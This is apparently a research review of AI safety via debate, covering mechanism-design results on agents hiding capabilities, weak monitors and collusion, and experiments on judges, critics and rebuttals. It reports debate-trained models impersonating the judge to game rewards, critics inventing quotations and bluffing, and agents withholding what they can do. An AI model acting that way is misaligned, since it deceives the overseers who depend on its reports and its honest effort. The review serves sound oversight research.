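In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask what a designer can achieve without knowing what the agents want or what they can do. In their model, an agent can hide a capability but not fake one, much as a debater can withhold a verifiable argument but not fabricate one. A critic could therefore pretend to be worse at finding flaws than it is.

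They prove a *revelation principle*: any outcome that some scheme can produce in equilibrium can also be produced by one in which each agent reports its aims and abilities and then receives a recommended action. The rewards must make it best for each agent to report honestly and follow the recommendation, and must also deter it from lying first and disobeying afterwards.

Asking doesn't always help. In one example, the designer tests a model before deciding which actions to permit. If more capable models are also better aligned, the designer can do as well as if it knew everything about the model. If they are worse aligned, the designer can do no better than to permit the same actions for every model, regardless of the test results.

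Another of their schemes, *peer scoring*, might expose a flaw that only one side knows about. It scores an agent's report by how well it predicts another agent's report. This works only if agents with different private information expect different reports from the other agent. If the critic can't detect Thorough's fault, Thorough's debater expects the same report from the critic whether or not the fault exists, so peer scoring can't expose him.

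The scheme could work if the critic ran even a weak test. Suppose the test raises an alarm for 30% of faulty programs and 10% of sound ones, and the critic reports the result honestly. If Thorough's debater knows about the fault but claims that the program is sound, the quadratic score that Bergemann and colleagues use costs him, on average,

(0.3 − 0.1)² + (0.7 − 0.9)² = 0.08

If hiding the fault is worth 1 to the agent, the designer must multiply the score by at least 12.5 to make honesty the better choice. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer can raise rewards without limit and knows what each type of agent expects. In practice, someone would have to estimate the 30% and the 10%.

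They also show how to use competition between two agents whose biases are unknown but related in a known way. Each agent chooses a number, and the human wants both numbers to match some fact about the world. If one agent prefers to be 0.3 too high and the other 0.3 too low, their squared errors add up to 0.18. A reward based on the gap between their choices can make this total as small as the designer likes. The reward has to correct each agent's bias, which the designer can work out from the gap only because the relationship between the biases is known. Penalising disagreement alone wouldn't be enough, because the agents could agree on the same wrong number.

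Unlike Hafer and Landa's voters, who decide for themselves, a judge model decides for a human and may be biased. Bergemann and colleagues consider a weak monitor that can see a stronger agent's bias and chooses the agent's reward. If the monitor can choose any reward, the agent does what the monitor wants. But if the human knows an upper limit on the monitor's bias, the human can get the agent to do what the human wants by limiting the monitor to a menu of rewards. The menu is designed so that misreporting the agent's bias would lead the agent to take extreme actions, which the monitor dislikes even more than what the human wants.

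The paper is preliminary, and agents in its general model report and act only once, so the model doesn't cover a debate that reopens after each vote. Like Hafer and Landa's theorem on open-debate voting, the paper's general results show only that the desired behaviour is one possible equilibrium. Bergemann and colleagues leave the harder problem of ruling out other equilibria, including those in which the agents collude, for future work.

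## Do further rounds make AI debaters reveal more in experiments?

There is little experimental evidence so far that further rounds make AI debaters reveal more. In the most direct test with language models, the critic's first statement helped the judge as much as a full debate. A study of debate training found that an extra turn helped when the judge was weak, but that turn went to the debater defending the answer, who has no reason to reveal flaws in it.

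Nearly all of these experiments measure whether the judge reached the right verdict, which is only an indirect sign of what the debaters disclosed. The judge may solve the problem alone when the critic says nothing useful, or carelessly reach the wrong verdict after the critic has identified the error.

The earliest tests used people. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Parrish and colleagues ran one-turn and two-turn debates about long passages in 2022, and neither length significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Two 2024 studies used language models as debaters. According to Elasky and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the evidence was hidden from the judge, while Kenton and colleagues found weak or no effects when the judge could see everything. Some of the benefit that Khan and colleagues found may therefore have come from debaters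 quoting passages the judge had not read.

### One critique or a full debate?

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger debating model with a weaker judge, three on the competitive-programming problems and two on the 120 visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The proposer always wrote a solution first. The judge then saw the solution alone, with the proposer's defence, with the critic's opening statement, or as part of a full debate with further speeches from both sides.

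The table shows the judge's macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solution alone | Proposer's defence | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
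| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

The last two columns never differ by more than 0.02. In the first three pairings, debate clearly beat the proposer's defence, mostly because the judge rejected more wrong solutions. In those three pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with or without the later speeches on 94–99% of questions. In the other two pairings, debate made no significant difference.

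Elasky and colleagues explain that the critic's opening already contains its objection. If the judge is willing to check that objection, further argument rarely changes the verdict. If the critic is no better than the judge at spotting errors, hearing more from it doesn't help either. Later speeches might reveal other errors, but these scores wouldn't reflect them unless the verdict changed.

Macro-F1 can make debate look better than it is. If half the solutions are right, a judge who guesses scores 0.50 when accepting half of all solutions but about 0.40 when accepting 90%. Judges accept more solutions when they hear only the proposer's defence, which could explain part of the gap between that condition and debate. The researchers later compared plain accuracy as well, and debate raised it by 10.8, 10.9 and 7.6 percentage points in the first three pairings.

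The judges may also have relied too heavily on the critic. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall on the programming problems was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that the judge often just adopted the critic's view, although critics probably also err more often on harder problems. Their transcript reviews found that this judge nearly always did its own checking, but the reported rates cover only correct verdicts, so the two findings are compatible. The judge and critic in each pairing came from the same model family or developer, so they may share blind spots that further speeches wouldn't expose.

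### Training with a rebuttal

A speech that doesn't change today's verdict might still affect what a model learns if the verdicts serve as its reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both debaters on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. They compared three formats:

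- an answer alone
- an answer and a critique
- an answer, a critique and a rebuttal from the debater who gave the answer

The judge voted eight times on each answer. The first debater's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest, apart from penalties for bad formatting or exceeding a word limit. The critic therefore gained whenever the judge rejected an answer, even if the answer was correct.

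Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the reward came from the known correct answers. In preliminary runs, adding a rebuttal brought no further advantage.

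The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critique still helped, and the rebuttal helped more than before. It kept the judge's verdicts more reliable during training and made the model's answers more accurate. With a rebuttal, training under the weakened judge produced answers nearly as accurate as training under the normal judge with only a critique.

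The rebuttal doesn't seem to have made the critic more forthcoming. The researchers reviewed transcripts, partly by automated means, and found that the critic facing a weakened judge mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the answer or falsely claimed that its opponent had misread the problem. Its valid objections were nearly always about copying errors. It wrote similar critiques when a rebuttal was going to follow, so the prospect of a reply didn't deter it from bluffing. The first debater used the rebuttal to make accusations in bold type and capitals, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without a rebuttal.

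### What could reconcile the two results?

Across the studies, one critique was enough for capable judges. For weak judges, results differed between studies. Rebuttals did not help gpt-oss-20B or Qwen3-4B, but they helped the weakened Gemini judge.

One possible explanation is that the rebuttal had more to correct in the training study. Elasky and colleagues did not train their critics, which rarely invented objections and mostly erred by approving wrong solutions. In the training study, training against a weak judge rewarded the critic for making things up. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Wells and colleagues found in similar experiments in 2026 that their critic also learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

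Suppose the critic falsely claims that the date program miscounts the year 2000. A judge that can run the program will dismiss the claim without help, but a judge that can't will need the proposer to show that the result is correct. If this explanation is right, the extra turn exposes flaws in the critique, not in the answer. Neither study tests this directly. A simple test would be to show a judge the same trained critiques with and without the rebuttals.

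The judges were also weak in different ways. The weakened Gemini judge was a fairly capable model whose reasoning was kept short, so it may have been able to follow a correction it couldn't have worked out itself. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions, so further speeches could convey little useful information.

The length of the experiments may matter too. A rebuttal that changes few verdicts could still make a difference over many training steps, because a model that finds an error the judge overlooks will keep exploiting it. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to single verdicts and say that later speeches might still be useful in training.

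### What should a critic gain by agreeing?

The critic in the training study earned its reward by attacking every answer, while Elasky and colleagues let theirs agree. A critic that can agree has less reason to invent objections, but the format becomes less adversarial and closer to asking a second model to check the work. Their results may therefore not apply to debates in which a debater has to defend a wrong answer.

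A critic that is allowed to agree also needs a different reward. The published debates involved no training, so no reward influenced what the critics said. The researchers have described the following rule for future training.

| Critic's position | Proposer's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with the solution | Positive for a win, negative for a loss | The opposite |
| Agrees, and the solution is right | None | None |
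| Agrees, and the solution is wrong | Negative | Negative |

This is not a zero-sum rule, because both debaters can lose. The last row gives the critic a reason not to let an error pass, but it doesn't guarantee disclosure. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1 and depends on the judge's verdict. A critic that has found the leap-year error and has probability *p* of convincing the judge can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

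from disclosing it. If the critic agrees with the program instead, and the judge has a 10% chance of rejecting it anyway, the critic can expect −0.1. It therefore does better to disclose the error when *p* is above 45%. A critic with two dates that break the program should easily pass that mark, but one that merely suspects an error may do better to agree. Under a zero-sum rule, the critic would voice the suspicion, but it would also attack sound programs.

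The same researchers had abandoned an earlier format in which two proposers each offered a solution. The debaters had no incentive to engage with each other, because a proposer gains nothing by finding fault with the other solution if the judge grades each one only on its own quality. A rule that rewards only the better solution would give each proposer a reason to criticise the other's.

Some evidence suggests that debate can work less well when debaters can more easily avoid competing. In preliminary runs for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, debates that allowed a draw did no better than training without a critic. Agreement under the rule above can still penalize both debaters, so it isn't quite the same as a draw. These runs therefore suggest a possible problem with the rule but don't test it directly.

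### When should the critic commit to its own answer?

A designer could ask the critic for its own answer instead of asking whether it agrees. Image experiments from 2026 suggest that the point at which the critic commits to its answer can determine whether the debaters have any reason to reveal useful evidence.

The experiments revised a game from Irving and colleagues' original paper on debate. The researchers divided each image into 36 squares. The judge, a small neural network, could see only four of them, while two debaters could see the whole image. The first debater named what the image showed, and the two then took turns choosing which squares to reveal. A search procedure chose the debaters' moves, so the results don't depend on how well a debating model was trained.

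The researchers compared three rules for the critic:

- **No answer:** it tries only to lower the judge's score for the first debater's answer.
- **Early answer:** it names its own answer straight after the first debater, before either reveals a square.
- **Late answer:** it names its own answer after all four squares are visible.

Under the early rule, the first debater's payoff is the judge's score for its answer minus the judge's score for the critic's answer. Suppose the first debater says that the image shows a 7, and no other answer would score higher. The critic's best move is then to say 7 as well, which makes the payoff zero whatever the judge sees. Neither debater then gains by choosing one square to reveal over another.

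Under the late rule, the critic waits, then names whichever answer the judge finds most likely at that point. The first debater must reveal squares that keep 7 the most likely answer, while the critic looks for squares that would make the judge favor another digit. The critic can still end up agreeing with the first debater, but only after both have had a reason to reveal something.

The table gives the judge's accuracy on handwritten digits. The researchers trained a separate judge for each format. In the two-turn version, each debater revealed two squares at once, and in the four-turn version they took turns revealing one square at a time.

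| Critic's own answer | Answers hidden from judge, two turns | Answers hidden from judge, four turns | Judge sees answers, two turns | Judge sees answers, four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 85.2% | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| Early | 58.4% | 58.6% | 94.0% | 88.3% |
| Late | 87.8% | 81.4% | 94.1% | 88.8% |

The columns with hidden answers come closest in these experiments to measuring disclosure, because the judge must decide from the revealed squares alone. Under the early rule, those squares were no more useful than random ones, with which a judge not trained for debate scored 60.6%. The first debater still named the right digit in about 94% of two-turn games and 89% of four-turn games, but it had no reason to show the evidence for it.

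When the judge could see the named answers, the timing hardly mattered, because the judge learned mostly to believe the first debater. The late rule also gave worse evidence than having the critic name no answer. The researchers still recommend the late rule and suggest testing it in more realistic debates, because a critic that never has to offer an alternative can attack without penalty and leave the judge too doubtful.

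Spreading the same four squares over more turns lowered accuracy in almost every case, and the researchers found no clear explanation. The limit on computation may partly explain the drop. Each game allowed 1,296 evaluations, enough for players to consider 36 options at each of two turns (36²) but only 6 at each of four (6⁴).

No debate format clearly beat letting a single debater choose all four squares for a trained judge. But when the judge had learned only from random squares and the debaters searched as hard as they could, the first debater named the right answer 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often than a debater without an opponent, depending on the set of images. The researchers think the opponent mainly prevented the first debater from exploiting the judge's mistakes. This resembles the main benefit of a critic in the debate-training study.

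### Prover-estimator debate in practice

When debaters have to commit affects which strategies are best, but debaters trained by trial and error may never find the best one. Guan and Hou (2026) tested this in *When Debate Fails* with prover-estimator debate, in which the critic, called the estimator, assigns probabilities to sub-claims instead of locating the flaw.

The experiments used small language models, starting with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to answer multiple-choice questions about passages that often ran to several thousand words. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human who checks the last claim. Training lasted up to 100 iterations. The estimator was trained at every iteration and the prover at every fifth, so that the prover would adapt to an estimator that had already adapted to it.

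Guan and Hou report that the debaters did not learn the honest behaviour that the theory predicts, and instead either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no useful information. They conclude that a reward can make honesty an equilibrium that ordinary training still fails to find.

Their experiment differs from the theory in two ways that may have contributed to this. The theory requires stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change because of small errors in the sub-claims. Guan and Hou addressed stability by having the larger model check each final claim several times and taking a majority vote. This makes the check more reliable, but small errors in the sub-claims can still change an argument's conclusion. They also trained the estimator directly on the larger model's labels for sub-claims, instead of on the rewards in the original protocol.

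The models' small size is another concern. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, which made its average error look smaller than it was. Guan and Hou argue that scale alone does not explain the failure, but a model with one billion parameters is a poor test of what a capable debater would learn. During training, they tracked the accuracy of the estimator's probabilities and the prover's reward, neither of which directly measures how many flaws were disclosed.

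### Who benefits from the last word?

When debaters speak in turn, some judges may favour whoever speaks last, regardless of the argument. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Four language models debated 145 questions with no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the winner. Each debater spoke three times.

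In the sequential version, each pair of models debated 290 times. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of these debates, and seldom more than 162. The second speaker did significantly better than chance in five of the six pairs, all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The second speaker may also have had the easier position to defend. Before each debate, one model read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own, then chose a side. Models often switched to the described judge's side, which left the opponent to defend the position the choosing model had believed. But the real judge had instructions to be objective and did not play the described judge. If the choosing model usually spoke first, the second speaker would often have had the side the real judge preferred. The choice of side probably mattered a good deal, because the judge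 chose the same position about 86% of the time when debates on the same question were repeated with different models or sides.

The questions have no right answer, so the results can't show whether the second speaker's advantage led to worse verdicts. Carro and colleagues also didn't measure whether hearing the opponent first made a debater disclose more.

People in a later experiment seemed to favour the *first* speaker. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models write 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and they took turns speaking, three times each. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and said who was guilty.

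They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. So they chose the first speaker's suspect 63% of the time when that suspect was guilty and 59% when that suspect was innocent. If the two groups were about the same size, as the study's design intended, overall accuracy was about 52%, barely better than chance.

However, the same side always spoke first in each story. With only four stories, the first speaker may have had the more suspicious-looking suspect by chance. So the experiment doesn't show that people generally favour whoever speaks first, and Carro and colleagues' results don't show that every model favours whoever speaks last.

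Experimenters can avoid most of this problem by having both debaters write at the same time and then swapping the order in which the judge reads their speeches. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used this design, citing the bias towards the second speaker.

### When the judge misses what is in front of it

Liu and colleagues mainly asked whether style could sway people when the evidence stayed nearly the same. They rewrote one side's speeches to include logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon, extra length or a misleading early emphasis. On average, this moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant alone.

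Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used such a technique. These participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Recognising the technique may have made people more sceptical, but those who noticed it may also have already been more careful readers.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction, so 8.6 points may overstate the effect of such techniques in general. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or tell the judge to ignore the jargon. The experiment shows that people can overlook a flaw in an argument they have just read, but it doesn't show whether another debater could have made them notice it.

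*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports more favourable results for human judges, from five experiments with 507 people. In the main debate experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, each giving three speeches of up to 100 words. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the accuracy of people who questioned a single AI adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

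Part of that sixteen-point rise may have little to do with the quality of the debate. The judges began below the 50% expected from guessing, so replacing their first answers with random ones would have raised their accuracy by nearly nine points. The final accuracy of 57.6% is therefore a more cautious measure of what debate achieved than the rise.

Discussing the arguments with each other didn't help these judges either. In a separate experiment, small groups of people read a debate and then talked about it among themselves. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The debaters took no part, so the experiment doesn't test whether another debate would reveal anything new.

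Debate affected model judges very differently. It lowered Gemma-3-4B's accuracy from 72.3% to 47.5%. In another test, where the researchers instructed judges to start from a false general belief about each topic, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. The debates came from a common set, so these differences reflect how the judges used the arguments, not how much the debaters disclosed. Every debate had the same number of rounds, so the results don't show whether more rounds would have helped the judges that did worse.

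A final experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compared learning to find flaws with learning to get a judge to accept them. The researchers trained a critic using the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong accurately, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on leading the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent to give the critic a useful signal.
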